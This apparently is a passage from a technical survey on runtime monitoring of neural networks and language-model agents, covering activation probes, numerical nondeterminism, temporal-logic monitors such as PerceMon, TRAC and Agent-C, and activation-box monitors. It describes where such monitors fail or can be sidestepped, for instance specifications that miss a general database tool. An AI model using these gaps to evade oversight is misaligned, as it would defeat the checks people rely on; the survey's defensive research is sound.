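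But vectors from a trained network are not random. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) argues that nearest-neighbour search can remain stable for modern embeddings. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) examines noun vectors from Qwen3-8B, each also 4,096 numbers long. In the early and middle layers, almost all of a vector's nearest neighbours came from the same noun in other sentences. In the last layers, the share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the most varied samples, still far above chance. Distances in this model clearly carry information, but two prompts that end in the same noun may have little else in common, and a monitor for dangerous requests needs neighbours that pose the same kind of danger.

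The distance between activation vectors can also hide a difference that is obvious along one direction. Suppose dangerous requests shift the activations by 4 units along a single direction, while each coordinate varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold halfway along that shift mislabels about 2.3% of vectors, whatever the dimension. The shift adds $4^2 = 16$ to the average squared distance between a safe and a dangerous vector. In two dimensions, the squared distance between two safe vectors averages 4, with a standard deviation of 4, so the extra 16 is four standard deviations. In 4,096 dimensions, the average is 8,192 and the standard deviation is 181, so the extra 16 is less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

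### How many dimensions trained activations use

The formula $\sqrt{2/d}$ assumes that activations vary equally in all directions. In trained networks, a few directions often have most of the variance. The *participation ratio*, which *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) uses to count the active directions, is

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal directions. It equals $d$ if all the variances are the same, and 1 if one direction has all the variance. For Gaussian vectors with unequal variances, the derivation above gives a relative spread of $\sqrt{2/\text{PR}}$.

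*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) measured the participation ratio in the final layer of six language models. It also compressed each vector to fewer coordinates, restored it, and had the model predict the next token from the restored version. The last column below shows the share of the layer's width needed to keep perplexity, a measure of prediction error, within 5% of normal. The two columns of spreads use the Gaussian formulas, so they are only a guide to real activations.

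| Model | Width | PR | Spread from width | Spread from PR | Width needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 1,024 | 1.17 | 0.04 | 1.31 | 75% |
| Pythia-70m | 512 | 113 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 19 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 71% |

By this measure, distances in trained layers have far more contrast than the layers' width suggests. But the directions with the most variance may contribute little to what the network computes. In GPT-2 small, two directions carry 90% of the final layer's variance, and removing the variation along them did not worsen predictions on a sample passage. A nearest-neighbour monitor on that layer would mostly compare vectors along two directions that barely affect the model's predictions.

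The number of dimensions a monitor must track depends on what it checks. In a middle layer of GPT-2 small, Quemy could account for 72% of the variation in the model's uncertainty about the next token with six coordinates. Keeping the full set of predictions within 15% of normal required about 384 of the 768 coordinates. A monitor for one narrow concept may therefore need only a few directions, if the engineer can find them.

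Other researchers estimate the *intrinsic dimension*, the number of coordinates needed to describe the surface on which the activations lie. They usually calculate it from ratios of distances between near neighbours. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, estimated it at about 5 to 37 in 28 models whose layers are 768 to 4,096 numbers wide. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peaks of 19 to 22 in six models, or 1 to 3% of the width. Larger models do not necessarily use more dimensions. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that, in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, the participation ratio of the subspaces it examined did not rise with width.

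These estimates are less reliable than their agreement suggests. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, note that the layers of most networks limit how much a change in input can grow, and prove that such layers cannot increase the true dimension. Yet the estimates typically rise over the early layers, so they cannot be tracking the true dimension. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimates reflect how evenly the variance spreads across directions.

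Estimates of intrinsic dimension also depend on the sample of text. Osman and colleagues found a higher value for nouns than for prepositions when they used more than 2,600 different nouns and about 43 prepositions, but a higher value for prepositions when they used 25 words of each kind, with 400 examples per word. There is good evidence that activations are far from evenly spread, but an engineer cannot tell from a figure such as 20 how many coordinates a monitor can safely ignore.

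### Small changes and repeated runs

Any threshold separates some vectors that are almost identical. Digital circuits face the same problem because they represent 0 and 1 with continuous voltages. Their designers leave a gap between the two voltage ranges, and each logic gate restores a slightly disturbed voltage to its proper level. Ordinary neural network training, however, does nothing to keep activations away from a threshold that an engineer chooses later.

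Even with identical input, the activations can differ between runs. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. In bf16, $256 + 1$ rounds to 256, so $(256 + 1) + 1 = 256$, while $256 + (1 + 1) = 258$. GPUs usually add in higher precision and round afterwards, which makes such errors much smaller but does not remove them.

*LLM-42* (2026) explains why a prompt's activations in a deployed model can depend on how many other people are using the service. The serving engine groups requests into batches as they arrive, and the GPU's routines, called *kernels*, divide long sums differently for different batch sizes. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) distinguishes this effect from differences between hardware or software versions, and from differences between runs in the same batch, whose usual cause is uncommon in modern language models.

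*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested how much numerical differences in activations matter to a monitor, using 768 probes that classified film reviews by sentiment or messages as spam. In bf16, changing the batch size moved Llama-3.1-8B's activation vector at the end of the prompt by a median of 1.3% of its length. In fp16, a 16-bit format with three more bits of precision than bf16, the change was 0.17%. In 32-bit precision, at least 99.9% of the vectors were identical to the last bit.

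These changes had little effect on the probes. Across all pairs of configurations, only 0.076% of their labels differed at the end of the prompt. The changes affected lists of nearest neighbours more. When the batch size changed in bf16, the two sets of ten nearest neighbours had an overlap of 0.95, where 1 means identical sets.

Generated text caused much larger differences. When the batch size changed in bf16, the model had chosen a different token by the twentieth token in 25% of cases. Across all pairs of configurations, 12.9% of probe labels at that point differed where the texts had diverged, compared with 0.15% where the tokens matched. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that accuracy on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, also varied across configurations, with a standard deviation above 5 percentage points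 in some cases.

A rate of 0.076% is about one label in 1,300, which is negligible for an average. For a rule that covers 1,000 steps, the chance that at least one label differs would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.00076)^{1000} \approx 0.53$$

if the differences were independent. In practice they cluster on inputs near the probe's threshold, so many runs would have none and a few would have several. Khatri tested batches of at most 16 requests and two easy tasks, and expects safety probes, which work with smaller margins, to be more sensitive.

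Engineers can largely remove this source of variation. When Khatri used 32-bit precision and changed only the batch size, the label stayed the same in all 201,960 comparisons. Some serving engines now offer kernels that give the same result for every batch size. Neither measure helps when the input changes slightly, for example because a cloud dims the camera image.

### A digital network has finitely many states

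One objection is that the contrast with discrete systems is false, because a digital network is itself a finite-state machine. Each bf16 number has 16 bits, so the 4,096 numbers in the Llama layer can take at most

$$2^{16 \times 4{,}096} = 2^{65{,}536} \approx 10^{19{,}728}$$

combinations of values. Schulte and Rügamer make a related point about language models. Finite sequences of tokens can produce only a countable set of hidden states, and such a set has a dimension of exactly zero. They add that the result does not carry over to models that read images.

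In principle, a table could list the correct label for every state, and the exact results for discrete monitors would then apply. But the table would be too large for anyone to fill in, since with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{50}$ prompts of even ten tokens.

Ordinary software also has too many states to list, so size alone doesn't explain why a neural network is harder to monitor. A program with one kilobyte of memory has $2^{8{,}192}$ possible states, or about $10^{2466}$. Sánchez and colleagues cite this *state explosion* as a limit on verifying conventional systems. Programmers avoid it with named variables. A variable such as "logged in" groups an enormous number of memory states under one name, and the program uses it to decide what to do next. The size of a network's state is a problem for monitoring mainly because nobody has supplied such groups.

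One advantage of continuity is that similar vectors in a neural network often have similar meanings, so a label learned from a few examples can extend to many others. Probes need this property to work on vectors outside their training set. The protocol lacks it, since changing one bit can turn a login into a logout.

### A monitor needs only its propositions

A monitor doesn't need the whole state to evaluate a rule. The rule about dangerous requests uses two propositions, "the activations indicate a dangerous request" and "the model calls a tool", and its evaluator stays the same size however large the network is. The difficulty is in the labelling function, which has to reduce 4,096 numbers to one truth value.

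Dimension makes that task harder because it increases the number of examples needed, whereas the protocol's labelling function needs none. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. In $d$ dimensions, such a probe can fit any labelling of $d + 1$ points, unless the points all lie in one hyperplane. With 4,097 training examples or fewer, a probe on the Llama layer can therefore fit even random labels. A perfect score on those examples doesn't show that the probe has learned the concept, so the engineer needs separate test examples. If the engineer already knew the 20 relevant directions, a probe restricted to them could fit any labelling of at most 21 examples.

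### Continuous values and continuous time

Continuous values and continuous time cause different problems. A network layer has finely graded values, but most networks compute them in discrete steps, so a monitor that reads every step misses nothing in between. A traffic light has only a few values but can change at any moment, while a car's speed is continuous in both value and time.

Sánchez and colleagues call a system *hybrid* if it combines continuous and discrete behaviour, as a digital controller in a moving car does. In such a system, only rules about the physical motion need a limit on how much values can change between samples, as in the obstacle example.

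A neural network's timing can make it easier to monitor than some discrete systems, because its layers compute in a known order. When programs run on several machines without a common clock, it may be impossible to tell which of two events came first.

### A protocol and a layer side by side

| | Login protocol | One layer of Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 4 message types | At most $2^{65{,}536}$ vectors per token |
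| Labelling | Read the message's type field | Build or train a function of 4,096 numbers, then test it on separate examples |
| Sensitivity | A slightly disturbed signal normally still gives the same message | Changing the batch size in bf16 altered 0.14% of the labels at the end of the prompt in Khatri's tests of three models |
| Cost of reading | A few bytes per message | 8,192 bytes per token, copied from the GPU |
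| Possible guarantee | An exact verdict on the observed run, if the trace is complete | An exact verdict on the labels, but only a measured error rate for the concept they stand for |

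## Deriving propositions from a network's outputs

The running example depends on the proposition "the detector reports a pedestrian with confidence of at least 0.8". A monitor can compute this from the detector's list of boxes, but the proposition does not identify which pedestrian was detected. Suppose another rule requires a detected pedestrian to stay detected until they leave the frame. If the detector loses a pedestrian in the road and finds a different one on the pavement in the same frame, the proposition stays true and the monitor reports no violation. Labels for a perception system therefore have to track individual objects. For a language model, the labelling function has to classify text by its meaning.

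### A changing list of objects

An STL formula refers to a fixed set of signals. Balakrishnan and colleagues note that an engineer can cover a fixed number of objects by giving each its own signals, for example $c_1$ for the confidence of the first object the detector lists and $c_2$ for the second. But if the detector lists a pedestrian before a car in one frame and after it in the next, $c_1$ jumps from the pedestrian's confidence to the car's, although nothing on the road has changed. When the car drives away, $c_2$ has no value, and a third object would have no signal.

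Reserving more signals makes the formulas very long. With room for 50 objects, the rule "every object was also in the previous frame" needs 2,500 comparisons, one for each pair of current and earlier entries. It also needs a delayed copy of every signal, because an STL inequality uses values from a single moment.

*Timed Quality Temporal Logic* (TQTL), which Adel Dokhanchi's group published in 2018, adds variables that stand for objects. The formula $\exists id\,\psi$ means that some object in the current frame satisfies $\psi$, and $\forall id\,\psi$ means that every object does. $C(id)$ is the object's class, and $P(id)$ is the detector's confidence. The pedestrian proposition becomes

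$$\exists id\,\big(C(id) = \text{pedestrian} \land P(id) \ge 0.8\big),$$

which works for an empty street and for a crowd. A quantifier can also come before a temporal operator, so that the formula selects an object in one frame and refers to it in another:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\forall id_1\,\Big(\big(C(id_1) = \text{pedestrian} \land P(id_1) \ge 0.8\big) \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\exists id_2\,(id_2 = id_1)\Big).$$

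This rule requires every confidently detected pedestrian to appear in the next frame too. A different pedestrian on the pavement does not satisfy it, because the equality compares the identity numbers that the tracker assigns. TQTL can also express deadlines by storing the time and frame number at one point in a formula and measuring how much time has passed since then.

*Spatio-Temporal Quality Logic* (STQL) adds geometry to TQTL. It represents a bounding box as a set of points, so a formula can compute the overlap of two boxes, compare their areas or measure the distance between their centres. An engineer can use this to write a rule that forbids an object from jumping across the image between frames.

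### PerceMon step by step

PerceMon (2021) checks STQL formulas while a perception system runs. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested it with CARLA, a driving simulator:

1. CARLA publishes images from the simulated car's camera through the Robot Operating System (ROS), a message bus on which any program can subscribe to a named stream of data.
2. A neural network called YOLO subscribes to the images, detects objects and publishes their boxes.
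3. The DeepSORT tracker subscribes to the boxes and adds identity numbers.
4. PerceMon subscribes to these messages, converts them to its own format and adds each frame to a queue. The queue's length depends on how many earlier and later frames the formula refers to.
5. PerceMon evaluates the formula on the frames in the queue.

PerceMon only receives messages that the other programs already publish, so the detector and the tracker need no changes. Its formula for consistent detections is

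$$\forall id_1\,\Big(\big(P(id_1) > 0.8 \land \textit{inside}(id_1)\big) \rightarrow \mathbf{Y}\,\exists id_2\,\big(id_1 = id_2 \land P(id_2) > 0.7\big)\Big).$$

This is the frame-to-frame rule from the first section, which requires that a confidently detected object was also in the previous frame. *Inside* stands for four comparisons between the edges of the box and fixed limits. These comparisons prevent false alarms about objects at the edge of the camera's view.

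The following run, invented for illustration, has one pedestrian who stays well inside the image.

| Frame | Identity and confidence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7: 0.75 | Satisfied | Confidence is too low for the rule to apply |
| 2 | 7: 0.85 | Satisfied | Object 7 had a confidence of 0.75 in frame 1 |
| 3 | none | Satisfied | There is no object to check |
| 4 | 7: 0.84 | Violated | Object 7 was not in frame 3 |
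| 5 | 12: 0.88 | Violated | Object 12 was not in frame 4 |
| 6 | 12: 0.88 | Satisfied | Object 12 had a confidence of 0.88 in frame 5 |

The detector misses the pedestrian in frame 3, but the monitor only reports a violation in frame 4, when the detector finds them again. If the detector never found them again, the monitor would never report the loss, because the rule starts from objects in the current frame. The earlier rule with $\mathbf{X}$ covers a permanent loss, but its verdict comes one frame later. In frame 5, the detector works correctly, but the tracker wrongly gives the pedestrian a new number. The monitor gives the same verdict for this error as for the detector error.

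A correct detector can also violate the rule. In one of Balakrishnan and colleagues' two scenarios, a partly hidden pedestrian suddenly decides to cross the road. If the detector finds this pedestrian immediately with high confidence, an object that was not in the previous frame appears well inside the image.

PerceMon's second formula is meant to ensure that an object's box overlaps its own box in the previous frame by at least 30%:

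$$\forall id_1\,\mathbf{Y}\,\exists id_2\,\big(id_1 = id_2 \rightarrow \textit{overlap}(id_1, id_2) \ge 0.3\big).$$

The printed formula is weaker than this description. If the previous frame contains any other object, $id_1 = id_2$ is false for that object, which makes the implication true. The formula then holds however far the first object has jumped, and the mistake is easy to overlook because it produces no alarms. Replacing $\exists id_2$ with $\forall id_2$ gives the intended check.

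The published results measure speed:

| Average number of objects | Consistent detections | Overlapping boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 microseconds | 7.3 microseconds |
| 5 | 14 microseconds | 23 microseconds |
| 10 | 540 microseconds | 630 microseconds |

The running time grows exponentially with the number of object variables in the formula, since $k$ variables and $n$ objects give $n^k$ combinations. With two variables, going from five objects to ten quadruples the number of combinations. The time for consistent detections grew by a factor of almost 40, so the number of combinations explains only part of the increase. The second scenario has a cyclist crossing a poorly lit road after sunset. Balakrishnan and colleagues chose both scenarios because detectors often fail in such conditions, but they do not report how many detector errors PerceMon caught or how many false alarms it raised.

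### Requirements on recorded data

Hekmatnejad and colleagues followed in 2022 with *Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic* (STPL), which combines TQTL with an established spatial logic and covers two and three dimensions. Their tool checks recordings rather than live data. Checking arbitrary formulas can take a very large amount of computation, so they identify a restricted class that they can check in polynomial time.

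Hekmatnejad and colleagues include a requirement that a new object receives a class within one second, "after which the object does not change class until it disappears". They count it as a violation when the class of the road user from the public driving dataset changed from cyclist to pedestrian within 0.2 seconds of the first frame. The change breaks the rule if the class has to stay fixed as soon as the detector assigns one, but not if it only has to stay fixed after the first second, so an engineer who translates the requirement into logic has to choose between these readings. Hekmatnejad and colleagues also suggest a looser version, in which the class only has to be right in four out of five frames.

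Some of Hekmatnejad and colleagues' checks need no human labels. They also used STPL to find inconsistent labels in public driving datasets, as the tool can process human annotations the same way it processes a detector's output. Where correct labels exist, a formula can limit how often the detector may deviate from them. They also cite a 2023 proposal to use TQTL to compare two pedestrian detectors in extreme weather.

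### A detector that is consistently wrong

A detector can satisfy every consistency rule above and still be wrong. Suppose it labels a cyclist as a pedestrian in every frame, with a confidence of 0.95 and a box that follows the cyclist smoothly. The class never changes, the boxes overlap and the confidence never drops, so the detector breaks none of the rules. A detector that reports a stationary pedestrian who does not exist also satisfies them. If the rules begin with "for every object", so does a detector that returns an empty list for every image.

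As with the missed pedestrian in the first section, a stricter formula over the same outputs would not help, because each of these output sequences would be correct in some other scene, whether a person running along the cyclist's path, a person standing still or an empty street. Consistency rules can therefore detect only outputs that would be wrong in every plausible scene, such as a cyclist turning into a pedestrian.

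Counting violations can make a worse detector look better. A detector that finds a pedestrian in every other frame with a confidence of 0.85 violates PerceMon's rule each time the pedestrian reappears, while a detector that never finds the pedestrian never violates it. Developers could therefore reduce the alarms by suppressing uncertain detections.

Further observations can expose some of these errors. For example, Hekmatnejad and colleagues require every three-dimensional box to contain at least one point measured by lidar, a laser sensor. A box around a non-existent pedestrian in empty space would violate this requirement, but a box around a cyclist mislabelled as a pedestrian would not. A second detector would expose the wrong label if it classified the cyclist correctly, but it may make the same mistake if both detectors were trained on similar images.

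### Language models as labelling functions

Propositions are harder to derive from a language model's reply than from a detector's output, which reports classes and confidences in fixed fields, because the reply may express the relevant fact in any wording or only imply it. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) describe TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), a system in which a language model labels each step and an LTL monitor does the temporal reasoning.

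TRAC treats the monitored model as a black box. At each step, the model receives an input and produces an output, such as an action, a reply or a single sentence. The labelling function takes the inputs and outputs so far and returns the set of propositions that hold. TRAC then updates the formula by progression and reports whether the rule is satisfied, violated or undecided. It also stores every step at which the formula changed, so a person can see which events led to the verdict.

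In one example rule from Alamdari and colleagues, a shop's assistant must not ship a product until payment is confirmed. The labelling function has to recognise a confirmation in any wording. If it mislabels "I'll confirm your payment as soon as it arrives" as a confirmation, TRAC treats the rule as satisfied and accepts a shipment that nobody has paid for. If it misses a real confirmation, TRAC wrongly reports a violation when the product ships.

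Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC's final verdicts are correct if the labelling function assigns every relevant proposition and never assigns a wrong one. The proof gives no guarantee when the labelling function is a language model that makes mistakes.

A version called TRAC with Reset restarts the formula after each final verdict, so that one violation does not end the monitoring. This makes the choice of labels more important. For example, a login satisfies the rule "no access to the account until the user has logged in", and the monitor then restarts the rule. The next access counts as a violation if "logged in" is true only at the moment of login, but is allowed if the label stays true for the whole session.

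### TRAC against language-model judges

The simplest alternative is to give a language model the complete log and the rules in plain English, and ask it to list the violations. Alamdari and colleagues tested such judges without examples, with examples, and with both examples and the correct labels for every step. They compared them with TRAC with Reset, using language models as labelling functions. The logs came from language-model agents in three simulated environments:

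| Environment | Agent's task | Rules | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPC-Trucks | Deliver 20 packages with one truck | 27 | Deliver package 2 before package 1 |
| TextWorld | Prepare a meal from a recipe | 4 | Examine an item in the step after taking it |
| ScienceWorld | Measure a temperature | 5 | Go through a door in the step after opening it |

The researchers scored each method by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of true verdicts that the method reports). TRAC scored highest, and even with small labelling models it outperformed the largest models acting as judges. Giving the judges the correct labels did not reliably help, which suggests that their main difficulty was temporal reasoning.

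The ground truth came from TRAC with Reset, using perfect labels from a program that read the simulator's state. TRAC would therefore have scored 100% if its labelling model had made no mistakes. A judge could be marked wrong for reading a rule differently, for example about when the rule restarts after a violation. Any error in translating a rule into LTL would also have become part of the ground truth. The comparison shows how well each method reproduces TRAC's verdicts, and a check by people reading the English rules would have been a more independent test.

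The labelling models were right about 98 to 99% of the time in ScienceWorld and 87 to 99% in TextWorld, but only 77 to 79% in IPC-Trucks. In IPC-Trucks, a model with 7 billion parameters did nearly as well as the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. One possible reason is that the labelling prompt covers a single action, while a fact such as whether a storage area is free depends on earlier actions. If so, giving the labelling function the history would help more than using a larger model.

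Alamdari and colleagues also tested temporal reasoning separately, using artificial logs with entries such as "Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer". Labelling these entries is trivial. The simple rule was that event A must occur and event B must follow at some later point:

$$\mathbf{F}\,(A \land \mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{F}\,B).$$

The complex rule allowed 16 alternative sequences of events. Half of the logs satisfied the rule, so guessing would be right half the time.

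With the simple rule, smaller models became less accurate once A and B were about ten steps apart, and eventually did little better than guessing. The strongest models stayed accurate at gaps of up to 1,000 steps, but even they became less accurate with the complex rule. More rules or more facts per step also reduced accuracy. Rewording the rules more precisely or adding the LTL formula made no reliable difference. The researchers did not test TRAC here, because it makes no mistakes when the labels are correct.

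The models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The models also had to answer without tools. A model that can run code could write a short program to check the log, which would amount to building a monitor.

### Predicting and preventing violations

Another version of TRAC tries to prevent violations. Before each step, it samples several possible continuations from the agent's model and calculates the share that would break a rule within the next three steps. If this share exceeds a threshold, TRAC intervenes in one of three ways:

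- **Resampling:** it generates five possible outputs and chooses the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- **Prompting:** it adds the remaining formula, in plain language, to the agent's prompt.
- **Substitution:** it takes the next action from a copy of the model that has instructions only to follow the rules.

Alamdari and colleagues ran each method 40 times per environment, with simpler tasks such as delivering five packages. They again measured violations using TRAC with perfect labels. For every combination of model and environment, at least one intervention reduced the violation rate without a significant loss in task performance. No intervention was best in every case, so a developer would have to test which one suits a given agent.

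TRAC's predictions are limited because the sampled continuations contain no new input from the environment. If opening a door reveals an obstacle, for example, the agent's next action may differ from every action TRAC sampled. TRAC also needs permission to query the agent's model repeatedly, whereas an ordinary external monitor only has to read the log.

### Tool calls as events

Many rules for AI agents concern the tools those agents use, such as a database search or a payment system. A tool call already has a name and arguments in fixed fields, so the labelling function can read them as easily as the message types in the login protocol.

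In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) define an event as a tool call's name, arguments, result and step number. Their language adds quantifiers over data to LTL, so a rule can require the agent to eventually close every file it opens. The framework can score a finished run or check each call before it happens. When it checks live, it evaluates rules with "eventually" only at the end of the run, because no unfinished run can violate them.

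Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on tasks with strict procedures. The mildest form of enforcement blocks a forbidden call with a warning, but lets it through if the agent repeats it with the same arguments. This improved compliance for five models, but two strong models did slightly worse. Ending the run after repeated violations was the worst setting for four of the seven models, because it left no chance to recover.

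*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that includes the state of the tools in each event. Suppose a customer wants a refund sent to a different account from the one that paid. The original payment method may appear only in the shop's database, so a monitor that reads only calls and replies could not tell that the accounts differ. Agent-C queries the database and checks each call while the model is still generating it. If the call breaks a rule, the model has to generate another one.

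In its developers' measurements, Agent-C raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Full compliance is largely a result of the design, which blocks forbidden calls. Agent-C does not protect against anything the specification leaves out. For instance, a rule that names only the order-lookup tool will not apply if an agent reads customer orders through a general database tool.

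Other systems also check both order and data. *MENTOR* (2026) blocks calls that violate a procedural manual and advises the agent on how to proceed. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues, 2026) applies a temporal logic with time bounds and quantifiers to recorded tool calls.

When several agents work together, each may know about different events. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) counts sending a message, receiving one, acting locally and choosing a branch as events. In the paper's example, one agent tests a software change and another decides whether to merge it. The change passes its first tests, then fails a later one, but the message about the failure is still on its way when the second agent decides.

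A monitor that reads a central log in order of sending would block the merge. Causal Past Logic evaluates the rule using only events whose effects have reached the deciding agent, so it allows the merge. Bollig proves that each agent can compute this verdict locally. The verdict correctly reflects what the agent could have known, even though the software is faulty. Unlike an external monitor, this method instruments the code, because the rules are part of the workflow's source code.

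### Free text

Rules about what an agent says require a different kind of event. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes TemporalGuard as checking past-time formulas over a conversation. A monitor must convert each message into a set of propositions before it can evaluate such formulas.

RvLLM (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) derives propositions from the context and the model's response together. An expert writes if-then rules, which have no temporal operators, and describes each term in plain language. One rule, from Singapore's railway law, is that no one on railway premises may chew gum. A language model then reads the context and response and marks each proposition as true, false or unknown. In a story about Alex, who chews gum on a train and accidentally spits it onto a stranger, "Alex chews gum" is true and "the stranger chews gum" is unknown.

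Zhang and colleagues report that adding RvLLM increased the detection rate for railway violations by 15.7 to 50.2%, depending on the model. RvLLM found nearly all the errors in 100 number comparisons, but only 52.2% of wrong solutions to inequality problems, for which the experts' rules were incomplete.

RvLLM can also send the model follow-up questions. If the model's answer is that 15.2 is greater than 15.12, a rule about multiplication implies that 152 is greater than 151.2. RvLLM then queries the model about the second pair and reports an error if the answers conflict. A model that gets both comparisons backwards passes this check.

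| System | Event or unit of observation | How it obtains propositions |
|---|---|---|
| TRAC | An input and an output | A program or language model labels them |
| AgentLTL | A tool call with its result and step number | It reads the fields |
| Agent-C | A tool call with its result and the tools' state | It reads the fields and queries the tools |
| Causal Past Logic | One agent's message, action or choice | It reads the agents' stored variables |
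| TemporalGuard | A message in a conversation | It maps the message to propositions |
| RvLLM | A context and a response | A language model interprets the text |

Some properties of free text can be checked without a language model. AgentLTL uses pattern matching to find every file path, identifier and number in an agent's final answer, and can require each to have appeared in some tool's output. This rule distinguishes an agent that searched the files from one that gave the same answer from memory, which checking the answer alone could not do.

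An answer can satisfy this rule and still be wrong. If an agent lists a folder containing two files and then names the wrong one as the location of a function, the monitor accepts the answer because both file names appeared in the tool's output. A correct answer from memory, however, violates the rule. Elkoussy and Perez therefore score correctness separately, by comparing the answer with the known location.

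## Deriving propositions from a single snapshot of activations

A detector that labels a cyclist as a pedestrian in every frame can satisfy every consistency rule about its outputs. But the cyclist may produce activations inside the network that are unlike those pedestrians produced during training. A monitor can test for this by comparing each new activation vector with a record of the vectors from the training data. Its labelling function then supplies a single atomic proposition, "the activation lies in the recorded set", without anyone having to interpret individual neurons.

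### Building the set and testing against it

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, describe the method as follows:

1. Choose a layer, usually one near the output.
2. Run the trained network on its training data and collect the layer's activation vector for every correctly classified input, sorted by class.
3. For each class, build an *abstraction*, a simple description of a region that contains all the collected vectors.
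4. In operation, let the network classify the new input, and read the activation vector at the chosen layer, for instance with a forward hook.
5. Check whether the vector lies in the region for the predicted class. If it doesn't, raise an alarm.

Because step 5 uses only the predicted class, an activation typical of cars raises an alarm if the network predicts "pedestrian". The method assumes that activations near the output are similar for inputs of the same class and different for inputs of different classes.

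If the monitor raises an alarm, the new vector differs from every vector collected for that class. Without an alarm, the new vector may still differ from all of them, since the region also contains vectors that never occurred. The monitor rejects most new inputs if the region is too tight and accepts almost anything if it is too loose.

### On/off patterns

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) represents each on/off pattern as a string of bits, with 1 for a positive activation and 0 otherwise. The region for a class contains every recorded string and every string that differs from one in at most $\gamma$ positions. The number of differing positions is the *Hamming distance*.

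A binary decision diagram stores these strings as a graph of yes-or-no questions about neurons. To increase the margin by one, the software drops one question at a time, accepting either value for that bit while keeping the others fixed. Starting from the string 001, this produces a region containing 001, 101, 011 and 000. In practice, the diagrams can handle about 200 neurons. For larger layers, Cheng and colleagues monitor only the neurons that most affect the score of the predicted class.

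The tested network classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. It misclassified 119 images per 10,000, and the reported percentages correspond to the following counts.

| Margin $\gamma$ | Alarms | Alarms on misclassified images | Misclassified images without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 37 |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 75 |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 100 |

A wider margin makes each alarm more likely to indicate a real error. The share of alarms that do so rises from 11% at $\gamma = 0$ to almost a third at $\gamma = 2$, but the monitor then misses 84% of the errors. In a second test, on stop signs, 54.54% of the alarms at $\gamma = 3$ indicated real errors. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of 240 images, which would make this 6 of 11 alarms.

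On/off patterns treat an activation of 0.1 the same as one of 50. The finer version divides each neuron's activations into four intervals, coded 00, 01, 10 and 11. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception*, an overview, notes that the Hamming distance then loses its physical meaning. Moving from the second interval to the third changes both bits, while moving from the first to the third changes only one.

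### Boxes around clusters

*Outside the Box* replaces the bits with ranges. For a set $X$ of vectors with $d$ coordinates, the box is

$$B(X) = [\min_{x \in X} x_1,\ \max_{x \in X} x_1] \times \cdots \times [\min_{x \in X} x_d,\ \max_{x \in X} x_d].$$

It takes $2d$ numbers to store, however large the training set, and a membership test takes at most $2d$ comparisons.

One box per class can contain a lot of empty space. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) gives an example with two neurons. The table lists the neurons' rounded activation vectors for six inputs that the network assigned to class 1.

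| Activation vectors | Network's answer |
|---|---|
| (0.08, 0.06) and (0.22, 0.16) | Correct |
| (0.69, 0.61) and (0.79, 0.71) | Correct |
| (0.29, 0.28) and (0.39, 0.38) | Wrong, because the inputs belong to class 2 |

A single box around the four correct vectors, $[0.08, 0.79] \times [0.06, 0.71]$, also contains the two wrong vectors, which lie between the correct pairs, so the monitor would accept both errors. Separate boxes around the two pairs, $[0.08, 0.22] \times [0.06, 0.16]$ and $[0.69, 0.79] \times [0.61, 0.71]$, exclude both errors and together cover about 5% of the single box's area. An on/off monitor would accept all six vectors because all their entries are positive.

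Henzinger and colleagues find such groups automatically with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each vector to the nearest of $k$ centres. They increase $k$ until adding another cluster barely brings the vectors closer to their centres. Both too few and too many clusters make the monitor worse. With one box per training vector, for example, it would reject every input that doesn't exactly reproduce a recorded vector.

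The boxes were also faster than the decision diagrams. On the digits, a box monitor for four layers took 8 seconds to build and 2 seconds to check 10,000 images, whereas an on/off monitor for one layer took 48 and 17 seconds. With 84 neurons, the on/off monitor ran out of memory. Henzinger and colleagues also tried *octagons*, which are boxes with extra limits on each pair of neurons. Octagons on one layer detected less and raised more false alarms than boxes on four layers, and took 121 seconds.

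Henzinger and colleagues prove that a monitor never rejects an input used to build it. They also prove that if the regions have *converged*, meaning that no further input from a known class would enlarge them, the monitor raises an alarm only when the input does not belong to the predicted class. No finite dataset can show that a region has converged. In their experiments, the researchers imitated convergence by adding the test images to the boxes, which removed the false alarms on those images.

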